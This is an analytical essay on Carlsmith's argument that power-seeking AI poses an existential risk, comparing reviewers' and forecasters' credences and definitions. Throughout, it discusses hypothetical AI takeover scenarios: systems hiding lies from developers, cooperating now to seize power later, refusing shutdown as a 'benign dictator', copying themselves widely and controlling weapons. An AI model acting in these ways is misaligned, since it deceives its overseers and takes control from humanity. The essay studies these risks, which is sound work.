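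The credences in High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment would be 100% and 26% if the threshold for high-impact harm were zero, and 26% and 100% if only the disempowerment of humanity could meet it. Someone who reports a low credence in the first and a high one in the second may therefore simply count only very large disasters as high-impact.

A high bar can also exclude some catastrophes. AI systems might take over quietly, after doing only a few trillion dollars of damage. If five of the 54 disempowerments in Carlsmith's 1,000 futures happened this way, the $16 trillion bar would exclude them, and the estimate of existential risk would fall from 5.1% to 4.7%.

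### Does the argument need a middle step?

Garfinkel wanted to skip the fourth premise because he didn't know what kind of harm to picture. A trillion dollars of damage could come from wrecked infrastructure, a financial crash or political unrest, and some of these would require a much more frightening kind of misalignment than others.

The kind of high-impact failure a reader pictures can greatly change their estimate for the next premise, Disempowerment. Carlsmith's chain has 135 futures with high-impact failures, 54 of which lead to disempowerment. Suppose that 75 of the 135 involve something like a financial crash, and nine of those lead to disempowerment. In the other 60, AI systems seize infrastructure and hold on to it, and 45 of those lead to disempowerment. A reader who pictures a crash would then give Disempowerment 12%, and one who pictures the seizures would give it 75%. To arrive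 at 40%, a reader has to consider both kinds of failure in proportion. If everything else stayed the same, the first reader's total would be 1.5% and the second's 9.6%.

Carlsmith agreed that the premise was ambiguous. In his own example, AI systems outgrow human institutions without damaging anything. Whether the premise covers this case depends on how literally we take the dollar figure, but losing most of the future to the AI systems' economy would be a high impact even without any damage.

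But the middle step usefully separates the chance that something goes badly wrong from the chance that people fail to recover. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to misbehave first, in ways that people can notice and correct, and he calls these incidents "warning shots". A bigger incident could lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements or even a global ban on some kinds of system. He points out that people have held back from promising or tempting technologies before. Nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in countries like the US, and ethical objections have stopped human cloning. Someone who estimates disempowerment directly could easily forget to allow for such responses.

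Carlsmith also gives three reasons why warnings might not be enough. People may notice a problem without being able to solve it, or may fix only the symptoms. If developers penalise a system for lying, for example, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. More capable systems may also give fewer warnings, because they can predict which attempts to gain power would fail, and the drop in warnings could look like progress on alignment. Finally, some developers may understand the danger and carry on anyway, as people have with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to reach a consensus on climate change by the 1980s, but the problem is still getting worse.

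Aschenbrenner was much more hopeful about recovery. He accepted that AI might do damage on the scale of climate change, but thought people would very probably stop it from taking over the world. China and Amazon are powerful and, in his view, poorly aligned with humanity's interests, yet competitors and institutions keep them in check. He expected the same of AI, because many other advanced systems would already exist when a dangerous one appeared, and some of them could fight it. Governments could also cut off its chip supply or bomb its data centres. He thought they would be willing to act, because societies are usually too cautious about new technology. During the Covid pandemic, for example, the US paused a vaccine over very rare side effects.

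Carlsmith replied that competition between AI systems doesn't help people unless people can still compete. No single human rules the world, and humans constantly hold one another in check, but chimpanzees are still powerless compared with humans. To serve as a warning, a system would also have to be dangerous enough to frighten the whole world into stopping a profitable industry but too weak to take over, and he suspected that this was "a narrow band".

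Carlsmith seems right that competition alone isn't enough, but it is less certain that the band is narrow. A system could frighten people by failing at something very ambitious, and how badly it fails depends on their defences as well as its abilities. If the band is narrow, the curve should be fairly flat beyond a trillion dollars, because a system able to do that much damage could usually do far more. Aschenbrenner's view implies that the curve should fall steeply.

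Multiplying the final medians from Good Judgment's panel of superforecasters for the first four premises gives about a 10% chance of a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, not far from Carlsmith's 13.5%. But the panel's median for Disempowerment was 5%, compared with his 40%, so the chance of reaching disempowerment is about 0.5%, a tenth of his. These figures are rough, because multiplied medians don't describe any one forecaster. Keeping the fourth premise can still be useful, because without it we would see a tenfold disagreement about disempowerment and miss the near agreement about serious damage.

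The step also lets a forecaster count the same reason for optimism twice, because Carlsmith's doubts about both premises rest partly on people responding to earlier trouble. But the fifth premise assumes that people have already had smaller warnings and still failed to prevent a trillion dollars of damage. That is some evidence that they would also fail to prevent disempowerment, although a disaster of that size might well change their behaviour even if the smaller ones hadn't.

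Dollar losses are a poor measure of how strongly an event would warn people about AI, because damage works as a warning only if people know that AI caused it and that the AI was seeking power. A trillion dollars lost to undetected fraud by an AI seeking power would satisfy the fourth premise without warning anybody. A failed attempt to seize a military network might cost very little but still frighten governments around the world.

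### Laws and forecasting tournaments use other bars

California's SB 53, the law on advanced AI models, has a much lower threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological or nuclear weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

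The law's financial threshold is a thousandth of Carlsmith's, but it applies to each incident separately. None of the 11,000 thefts of $100 million each would reach it, although their combined damage would exceed Carlsmith's. The law also covers people who use an obedient model to build a weapon, which doesn't involve misaligned power-seeking.

A low threshold makes sense for a law meant to make companies take precautions before anything terrible happens, but it would be less useful in Carlsmith's argument. Given the first three premises, the chance of at least one billion-dollar incident by 2070 might be 95%. The fourth premise would then barely distinguish safe futures from dangerous ones, and the conditional probability of disempowerment would have to fall to 27% to keep the overall estimate the same.

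The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used death tolls instead. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, Hadshar reports the median forecasts of the chance that AI would cause each by 2100. Superforecasters put it at 2.13% for catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction, while AI experts put it at 12% and 3%.

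These pairs of forecasts give two more curves. The table compares them with the curves of Carlsmith and the Good Judgment panel, and with the tournament's forecasts for nuclear weapons. The last column shows how likely the worse outcome is if the lesser one happens, assuming the worse outcome always includes the lesser one. All the figures in that column except Carlsmith's are again ratios of medians, so they show only the rough shape of each group's view.

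| Forecast | Lesser outcome | Worse outcome | Worse as a share of lesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, AI by 2070 | $1 trillion of damage: 13.5% | Disempowerment: 5.4% | 40% |
| Good Judgment panel, AI by 2070 | $1 trillion of damage: 10% | Disempowerment: 0.5% | 5% |
| Tournament experts, AI by 2100 | Over 10% of people die: 12% | Extinction: 3% | 25% |
| Tournament superforecasters, AI by 2100 | Over 10% of people die: 2.13% | Extinction: 0.38% | 18% |
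| Tournament superforecasters, nuclear weapons by 2100 | Over 10% of people die: 4% | Extinction: 0.074% | 2% |

The superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but they thought an AI catastrophe was about ten times more likely to lead to extinction. This fits Carlsmith's contrast between nuclear contamination and a capable agent that resists being stopped. Even forecasters who think AI disasters are unlikely seem to think such disasters would be unusually hard to contain.

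AI also accounts for much of the tournament's overall extinction risk. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median superforecaster put the total risk from all causes by 2100 at 9% for catastrophe and 1% for extinction, and the median expert put it at 20% and 6%.

The thresholds are hard to compare. Hadshar lists Carlsmith's figure of about 14% for a trillion dollars of damage beside the tournament's forecasts for catastrophe, with a note explaining where the figure comes from. But the tournament's threshold for catastrophe is the death of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. Covid cost the United States sixteen times Carlsmith's threshold and killed well under 1% of the world's population. So Carlsmith could agree with the superforecasters' 2.13% even though his own figure is more than six times as high.

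We also cannot place the tournament's catastrophe between Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises, because damage, deaths and loss of power don't always rise together. AI systems could kill a tenth of humanity but fail to take control, or take control while killing hardly anyone.

The probability of extinction is an especially poor substitute for the probability of disempowerment. Some of the tournament's forecasters argued that extinction was unlikely because millions of people live in very remote places and an AI would have little reason to go to the great effort of killing them. This is a good argument about extinction, but it gives no reason to think disempowerment is less likely, because those people could survive in a world run entirely by machines.

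A broader definition of a bad outcome can also bring opposing forecasts closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* compares sceptics with people who were concerned about AI. Their forecasts of existential catastrophe were about 20 percentage points apart. When the question covered a wider range of severe outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group gave 40%. Since the definition and the period both changed, we can't tell how much of the narrowing comes from the definition.

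### What counts as disempowerment?

The fifth premise requires misaligned power-seeking to permanently disempower "~all of humanity". Garfinkel called this the idea most in need of clarification. He had no doubt that it applies if AI systems kill everyone, or if a government made up entirely of AI imprisons or persecutes people. Carlsmith said these cases were close to what he mainly had in mind, but he also counted futures in which nobody persecutes humans but they lack the resources or opportunities to pursue their goals, particularly on the scale that expansion into space would have allowed.

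Garfinkel's first hard case came from *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson's book about a world dominated by "ems", computer emulations of human brains. Garfinkel imagined that developers made them by training AI to imitate people very closely. If the ems hold nearly all the power, has humanity lost it? Carlsmith said the answer depends on whether ems count as human, and he tends to think literal emulations of humans do. If they don't, he said, it also depends on how far people intended the change.

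People might hand over power through a long series of voluntary, mutually beneficial trades and end up in a world that most of them wouldn't have chosen on reflection. Carlsmith called this an edge case for his definitions that could matter in practice. It resembles gradual disempowerment, a pathway that his premises may leave out. If the AI systems did only what their owners wanted, the trades might not involve misaligned power-seeking.

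The speed at which humans lose power also matters. Garfinkel asked whether many different systems could each remove a small "unit" of human control, year after year, with no single disaster. Carlsmith thought this was possible but was more optimistic about people noticing and stopping a slow version. He gave most weight to the possibilities that some group of AI systems gains a decisive advantage and takes nearly all the power, or that misaligned systems all over the world gain power in different ways over a short period, perhaps less than five years. A reader who imagines a process lasting decades should therefore expect more chances to correct it, and may reasonably give a lower credence for Disempowerment.

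Another of Garfinkel's cases was a benign dictator, an AI that cares about human welfare and inequality but won't let anyone shut it down or change it. The average person might have as much freedom under its rule as today. Carlsmith was inclined to say this isn't the relevant kind of disempowerment if humans are still free to direct "tons of resources" as they like.

That answer is hard to combine with his suggestion to Garfinkel that if people get AI wrong, humans will have very little influence over the future "relative to what would've been possible". Suppose that everyone on Earth becomes ten times richer, but AI systems permanently take control of the rest of the galaxy. People direct far more resources than they do today, so they haven't lost power by the first standard, but they have lost almost all of it by the second.

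People might also lose only part of their power to an AI system but be unable to recover it. The system might have copied itself onto so many computers that removing it would mean shutting down the internet, or it might control weapons that make further conflict too destructive. People could then agree to share power with it. Carlsmith doesn't count this as complete disempowerment, but he considers the situation dire and doubts that it would last, because the AI would still have reasons to seek more power.

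These choices can change the credence in the fifth premise a great deal without affecting the total. Suppose someone shares Carlsmith's beliefs but also counts 30 futures with a benign AI dictator as disempowerment. Disempowerment then occurs in 84 of the 135 futures instead of 54, which raises the credence in the fifth premise from 40% to 62%. If none of the 30 is an existential catastrophe, the credence in the sixth premise, Catastrophe, should fall from 95% to about 61%, because 51 of the 84 are catastrophes. The total is still 5.1%, so two people could give very different credences for both premises and still agree about which futures are existential catastrophes.

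### Is it a catastrophe?

Real disagreements about the sixth premise are partly about values. Carlsmith gave the premise 95%, Garfinkel gave it 75%, and the superforecasters' final median was 40%. Aschenbrenner suggested "a 50% haircut" for the step from disempowerment to catastrophe, or a credence of about 50%.

Aschenbrenner thought that if people failed to stop an AI takeover, it would probably be because they didn't mind it much. He expected people to fight an AI with terrible objectives and usually win, so most successful takeovers would involve AI that was only slightly misaligned. His example was a system that maximises economic output, properly understood. It might neglect opera, but he thought it could easily do better than present-day society. He compared the likely result to government by a political party one dislikes.

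In Carlsmith's chain, 51 of the 54 disempowerments are catastrophes. Suppose people prevent 48 of those catastrophes but none of the other three disempowerments. Six disempowerments remain, and three of them are catastrophes. The credence in Disempowerment falls from 40% to about 4%, and the credence in Catastrophe from 95% to 50%. So someone who is optimistic about correction can lower both without contradiction, and a low answer to the sixth premise need not reflect unusual values.

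The superforecasters' individual answers show a similar pattern. Before they discussed the questions, nine of the 21 gave Catastrophe at least 95%, and eight gave it 20% or less. The median credence in Disempowerment was 20% in the first group and about 3% in the second. This is what we would expect if Aschenbrenner's argument is right, although some superforecasters may have given low numbers to every frightening outcome.

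Some of the low answers probably come from misreading the question. AI Expert #9 gave Catastrophe 10% but put the probability of all six premises at 15%. If the 10% were conditional on the first five premises, the total could not be higher than 10%. AI Expert #4 gave 5% for Disempowerment, 6% for Catastrophe and 5% for the total, though the first two figures alone limit the total to 0.3%. Both may have answered the sixth question with their overall probability of an AI catastrophe.

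The panel's median for Catastrophe fell from 76.5% in that first round to 40% in the last. More forecasters had joined by then, so we can't tell how much of the change came from discussion. Very few forecasters may hold a view near 40%, since nobody in the first round answered between 20% and 50%.

Carlsmith disagreed with Aschenbrenner about both the facts and the values. He expects that in most futures where the first five premises hold, people want to stop the takeover and can't. He also doubts that a slightly misaligned system would produce a fairly good future. A measure like economic output is correlated with human welfare today, but might not be if a very powerful system maximized it. He thinks the systems will probably have goals unrelated to what people care about. He isn't worried that they will be evil like the Nazis, whom Aschenbrenner had used as a comparison.

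Aschenbrenner's second reason was that AI might have better values than humans. Evolution is crude but produced creatures with a sophisticated morality, so AI training might do the same. Carlsmith found this unconvincing because a program designed to lose at chess wouldn't start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, just because it became more intelligent. He asked whether Aschenbrenner expected a system trained to maximise clicks on a website to end up with something like human morality. He thinks the values worth pursuing depend closely on what humans happen to care about. A reader who believes that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover the same moral truths could reasonably give a much lower credence.

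The answer also depends on what we compare the AI's future with. Garfinkel suggested that competition might push all advanced digital minds towards similar traits, whether or not people solve alignment. If so, people would lose less by being disempowered. He also thought an accidental takeover could be morally better than none if humans would otherwise enslave AI systems or create ones that suffer. Carlsmith accepts that sharing power with AI may ultimately be right, and that AI systems may have moral claims of their own. But he wants people to choose this deliberately, once they understand it, and his premise covers only cases where AI forces it on them.

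Even the definition of existential catastrophe is open to disagreement. Carlsmith loosely follows the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. If potential means the best future that is still possible, an AI takeover might not destroy it, because the AI could choose to create a wonderful world, however unlikely that is. If potential means the expected value of the future, a takeover probably counts as an existential catastrophe, but so might the discovery that the universe is much smaller than we thought. Carlsmith leaves this unresolved and invites readers to use their own definition.

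This uncertainty has a limited effect on the total. If Carlsmith replaced his 95% for the sixth premise with the panel's 40%, his estimate would fall from 5.1% to 2.2%. If he instead adopted the panel's 5% for Disempowerment, it would fall to about 0.6%. A forecaster can also report only the probability of disempowerment, which is 5.4% using Carlsmith's credences for the first five premises, and let readers decide how bad that would be.

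## How much does the end date matter?

Carlsmith chose 2070 because it falls within many readers' lifetimes, but he says the main arguments don't require APS systems to arrive in any particular period. The timing affects how much we can learn about the risks from today's AI. His credences are for 2070, and he says a later date would raise them.

The end date is part of the definition of the event being estimated. Any catastrophe that happens by 2070 also counts as happening by 2100, so moving the end date from 2070 to 2100 must raise a consistent person's total probability or leave it the same.

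### What a late arrival leaves out

"By 2070" applies to all six premises. If APS systems become feasible in 2068, Timelines is true, but only two years remain for developers to build and deploy them and for the systems to disempower humanity. Some of the later premises will then probably be false because there is too little time.

The table gives invented arrival dates for the 650 of Carlsmith's 1,000 futures in which APS systems become feasible by 2070. The systems are assumed to be equally dangerous whenever they arrive, so about 11% of the futures in each row eventually end in catastrophe.

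| APS systems become feasible | Futures | Catastrophe by 2070 | Catastrophe eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2040 | 250 | 27 | 27 |
| 2041–2060 | 250 | 21 | 27 |
| 2061–2070 | 150 | 3 | 16 |
| Total | 650 | 51 | 70 |

In 19 of these futures, the catastrophe comes after 2070. A distant enough end date would raise the total from 5.1% to 7.0%, even before counting systems that become feasible after 2070.

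A reader could also get 7.0% by accident. Because the fifth premise includes the word "permanently", readers may think about the long run and estimate whether AI would ever disempower humanity instead of whether it would do so by 2070. If they apply the date to Timelines but forget it for the later premises, they will include those 19 futures.

### The risk if the systems arrive

We can separate each person's forecast of AI progress from their judgement about danger by dividing their total by their credence in Timelines. This gives their probability of catastrophe by 2070, given that APS systems are feasible by then.

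The table does this for Carlsmith and seven of the twelve reviewers, including three not mentioned earlier: the philosophers David Wallace and Christian Tarsney, and the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda. The last column is the product of each person's answers to the later premises, because the published totals are rounded.

| | Timelines | Total | Risk given APS systems by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
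| Lifland | 65% | 30% | 46% |
| Wallace | 10% | 2% | 17% |
| Nanda | 65% | 9% | 14% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 5% | 8% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 3.5% | 6% |
| An anonymous reviewer | 90% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% | 1.4% |

Wallace's total is less than half of Carlsmith's, but his conditional risk, 17%, is twice as high. (He gave no answer for Catastrophe, so the 17% treats every disempowerment as a catastrophe. Treating Carlsmith's answers the same way hardly changes the comparison.) Wallace is slightly more hopeful about alignment, at 30% for Alignment Difficulty against Carlsmith's 40%, but he gives 95% to High-Impact Failures and 75% to Disempowerment. His total is low mainly because he doubts that the systems will arrive by 2070. Carlsmith considers anything below about 10% for that premise "weirdly confident".

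The anonymous reviewer has the same 2% total as Wallace, but for nearly the opposite reason. The reviewer is 90% confident that APS systems will arrive but gives only 10% to High-Impact Failures, partly because they expect people to learn from warning shots. Although their totals match, Wallace's answers would imply about seven times as much risk as the reviewer's if APS systems became feasible tomorrow.

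Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel also expect a later arrival than Carlsmith does, but their estimates of conditional risk are still far below his. It is fair to call them, but not Wallace, optimists about the systems themselves.

Unlike the total, conditional risk depends on what a person counts as an APS system. The three readers in the earlier example had the same beliefs and almost identical totals, but they set different capability bars, so dividing each total by Timelines gives 8%, 6% and 12%. Wallace may have had more powerful systems in mind than Carlsmith did, which would explain some of the gap between them.

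The end date still affects the conditional figure. Someone who gives Timelines only 10% probably expects that any systems arriving by 2070 will arrive near the end of the period. In the invented example, the risk by 2070 is 11% for systems that arrive before 2041 but only 2% for those that arrive after 2060. Wallace's 17% may therefore understate the risk he would estimate over a longer period.

### The superforecasters' two dates

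Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a final median probability of 1% to a catastrophe by 2070 in which all six premises are true. On a separate question, which assumed that AGI exists by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that losing control of it would lead to extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200.

The extra 130 years alone don't explain the sixfold difference between the two estimates, because only the 6% assumes that AGI arrives. The panel gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance, so the probability that it arrives by then and leads to catastrophe by 2200 is about 0.40 × 6% = 2.4%. This product is only a rough guide because it combines medians from separate questions.

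The remaining difference, between 1% and 2.4%, could have several causes besides the later date. The 2200 question doesn't require strong incentives, hard alignment or a trillion dollars of damage, so it includes catastrophes that the six premises leave out. It also concerns AGI, which the panel thought much less likely by 2070 than APS systems. Nobody asked the panel to estimate the probability of the same outcome by both dates, so we can't tell how much the extra time added.

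### Time as a source of hope

Soares's credences in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* leave about a 23% chance of avoiding the catastrophe by 2070. Most of this, as he wrote, comes from the possibility that "we have more time than I expect". Fifteen of the 23 percentage points are the chance that APS systems won't be feasible by 2070, and the other eight are the chance that they will be feasible but won't cause the catastrophe by then.

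A late arrival could merely postpone the catastrophe until after the end date, as in the invented example above. If Soares believed that, and thought the systems would certainly arrive eventually, his total would rise from 77% to about 90% with a distant enough end date. But he expects systems that arrive late to be much less dangerous. He gave no number, but if he put the risk from late systems at 40%, for example, his total without an end date would be about 83%.

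Two people could assign the same probability to the Timelines premise and still disagree about whether a delay would prevent a catastrophe. An estimate that stops at 2070 doesn't show this disagreement, because it counts every case where AI arrives after 2070 as one without a catastrophe.

### Forecasts for a thousand years

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its comparison of concerned and sceptical forecasters in April and May 2023, with 11 people in each group. The concerned group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

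The two groups hardly converged. The concerned group's median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Several concerned participants attributed their change to new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, not to the sceptics' arguments.

The narrow definition of existential catastrophe required either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, in which the population stayed below one million or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year. A world in which AI systems hold all the power but billions of people live comfortably wouldn't count, though it could satisfy all six of Carlsmith's premises.

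The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%, but they covered a broader set of outcomes. This set also included AI halving the human population or causing average well-being to fall below 4 on a 10-point scale. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, also gives forecasts for the broader set by 2100, so we can separate the effect of adding outcomes from the effect of extending the period.

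| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 20 points | 167 to 1 |
| Broader set by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27 points | 4.6 to 1 |
| Broader set by 3023 | 40% | 30% | 10 points | 1.3 to 1 |

In percentage points, all of the convergence between the groups comes from the longer period. Broadening the outcome widened the difference from 20 points to 27, and extending the period then cut it to 10. In ratio terms, most of the convergence comes from the broader outcome, which reduced the ratio between the groups' estimates by a factor of about 36. The longer period reduced it by a factor of about 3.5.

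Percentage points are more useful for deciding how much harm to expect, while ratios show how differently the groups see an event that one of them considers almost impossible. We also have no forecast of the narrow outcome over a thousand years, so we can't check whether extending the period first would give a different split.

The broader set also includes other kinds of disaster. The sceptics put a 4% chance on people's misuse of AI causing a large fall in well-being by 2100, twice the concerned group's figure. This could make up about half of the sceptics' 7.6%, and it needn't involve an AI seeking power. The two groups may therefore agree more about how badly AI could turn out than about the danger Carlsmith describes.

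The forecasts for separate periods show how much the end date affects the comparison.

| When one of the broader outcomes first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The concerned group expects nearly all of the danger this century, while the sceptics expect most of it after 2200. The sceptics' column adds up to almost 110% because each figure is the median of a different set of answers. Subtracting 70% from 100% gives the sceptics a total of 30%, but adding their three periods gives about 40%, the same as the concerned group. The remaining 10-point gap may therefore be partly an effect of using medians.

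The sceptics expected AI progress to continue. They gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the concerned group gave 88%. But when asked what year AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the median sceptic said 2450 and the median concerned participant said 2045.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that some sceptics expected the long delay because they thought important tasks would still need people, robots would improve more slowly than software, or society would adopt AI slowly. The sceptics also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%. One sceptic said their view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd to 24th centuries.

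A low estimate for 2070 or 2100 may come from someone who expects AI to be safe, or from someone who expects it to be dangerous later. The thousand-year forecasts help to distinguish these two views, but they are much less reliable, and participants in both groups stressed how uncertain they were about the distant future.

### What changes if the systems are close

By late 2026, many forecasters expected very capable AI well before 2070, though they disagreed widely about how soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from that spring in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a commercial system had to outperform strong professionals at nearly all the useful non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no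 more than five times the cost of human labour.

The experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, their median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Their probability of AGI by 2065 is therefore about 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%, close to Carlsmith's 65% for APS systems by 2070, although AGI is a much more demanding standard. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

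The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the reviewers Kokotajlo and Lifland, expects much faster progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that an AI company will probably be able to replace all its human researchers with AI during 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

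Their biggest piece of evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. METR's plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, so the forecast for 2027 depends heavily on an uncertain measurement. The group has also moved its forecasts both later and earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 in April 2025 and 2030 that November. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April 2026 his median for fully automated coding had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid 2028.

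Recent forecasting errors give some reason to favour the earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. But 18 months of results can't show whether superforecasters are also wrong about catastrophes decades from now.

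Earlier arrival of APS systems raises the total for 2070 in two ways. If APS systems are certain to be feasible by 2030, Timelines rises to 100%, which alone raises Carlsmith's total to 7.9%. His later credences should also rise if some of the doubt in them comes from systems that arrive too late to do much by 2070. In the invented example above, systems that arrive early eventually cause a catastrophe in about 11% of futures, and all of those catastrophes happen by 2070. The total should therefore rise to about 11%, three points more than if only Timelines were updated.

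The news would also change some reviewers' totals much more than others'. If everyone raised Timelines to 100% and changed nothing else, Wallace's total would rise from about 2% to 17%, while the anonymous reviewer's would barely move. Wallace might need to change other estimates too, because he suspects that learning to build APS systems is closely connected with learning to understand their goals. If developers built them soon without that understanding, he would lose a reason for optimism about alignment.

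How fast progress affects the danger itself is less clear. Soares would expect worse odds because people would have less time to prepare. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their 22 participants how the risk by 2100 would change if world output grew by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten said the risk would be higher, eight said lower and four expected no change. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others took it as a sign that more dangerous systems were coming.

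Forecasters could avoid some of these problems by estimating the risk within a fixed period, for example 30 years, after the first APS system arrives. A system that arrived in 2065 would then have as much time to cause a catastrophe as one that arrived in 2030, and a change in Timelines wouldn't automatically change how much time the later premises allow. But forecasters would have to agree on when the first APS system arrived, and under a loose reading of Carlsmith's definition, one may already exist.

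## Did the reviewers disagree about the world or about the wording?

The reviewers disagreed mostly about the world, although wording explains some of the oddest answers. The table lists the credences of the twelve reviewers, Carlsmith, and Good Judgment's panel, ordered by total.

| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
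| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for the last three together | – | – | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
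| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Superforecasters (final medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
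| Range of the twelve | 10% to over 99% | 20–90% | 0.1–95% | 10–95% | far below 1% to 95% | far below 0.1% to 98% | 0.00002% to over 77% |

Soares's figure for Alignment Difficulty is conditional only on APS systems being feasible. Some people's totals differ from the product of their answers. The highest total is almost four million times the lowest.

Eight reviewers besides Thorstad gave credences for all six premises. The logarithm of the product of a reviewer's credences is the sum of their logarithms, so a premise's share of the spread in the results is the covariance of its logarithm with the logarithm of the product, divided by the variance of the latter. Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment each account for about 25% of the spread, Timelines for 20%, High-Impact Failures for 17%, Catastrophe for 11% and Incentives for 2%. These reviewers therefore disagree about several premises,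 and clarifying any one of them would leave most of the spread in place.

### Garfinkel and Anonymous 1

Garfinkel gave 15% to Alignment Difficulty and 50% to High-Impact Failures. Anonymous 1, a software engineer on an AI research team, gave 80% and 10%. The products are nearly equal, at 7.5% and 8%. If Garfinkel had read Alignment Difficulty loosely enough to give it 80%, his credence in High-Impact Failures should have fallen to about 9%, close to Anonymous 1's 10%. Two people with identical beliefs could have produced these numbers by placing the boundary between the two premises differently.

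Garfinkel counted only fairly serious lapses, which fits this explanation because it would lower his figure for Alignment Difficulty. But most of his review argues that developers can probably train dangerous power-seeking out of their systems. He imagines a toy car that can turn its engine on or leave it off. Turning it on opens up vastly more routes, so for almost any goal about where the car should go, the best plan starts with turning it on. People can still easily train the car to leave the engine off by penalising it each time it turns the engine on. Giving the car a thousand more speeds would make the engine more useful for most goals, but it wouldn't make the training any harder.

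Garfinkel also puts little weight on human power-seeking as evidence about AI, because violence and manipulation often helped humans survive and reproduce, whereas developers would almost never reward an AI system for murder. Ordinary feedback would turn a helpful assistant into a would-be conqueror only if people kept rewarding worse and worse behaviour for a long time. Carlsmith replied that he was more worried about developers rewarding good behaviour with a bad cause, such as a plan to cooperate now and take power later. He also pointed out that a system that has learned to plan can do things nobody rewarded. Garfinkel was unsure how much planning adds to the danger, but he and Carlsmith clearly disagreed about what training does.

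Anonymous 1 is optimistic for different reasons. They expect warning shots and feedback loops to prevent high-impact failures, even if alignment is hard. They also find Carlsmith's comparison with climate change misleading, because far more people and companies can emit greenhouse gases than will be able to build APS systems, and a problem involving a few large developers should be easier to correct.

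Garfinkel mainly expects developers not to produce seriously misaligned systems, while Anonymous 1 mainly expects people to stop such systems before they do great harm. If laboratories kept producing deceptive models but caught them in time, Garfinkel would have reason to raise his 15% estimate, while Anonymous 1 would have seen what they expected.

The boundary could still explain part of the reversal, since one reader might treat a feedback loop as part of practical alignment and another might treat it as a response to a failure of alignment. Anonymous 1 gave Disempowerment 90% on the assumption that high-impact harm had happened, so they may also have counted only severe harm as high-impact.

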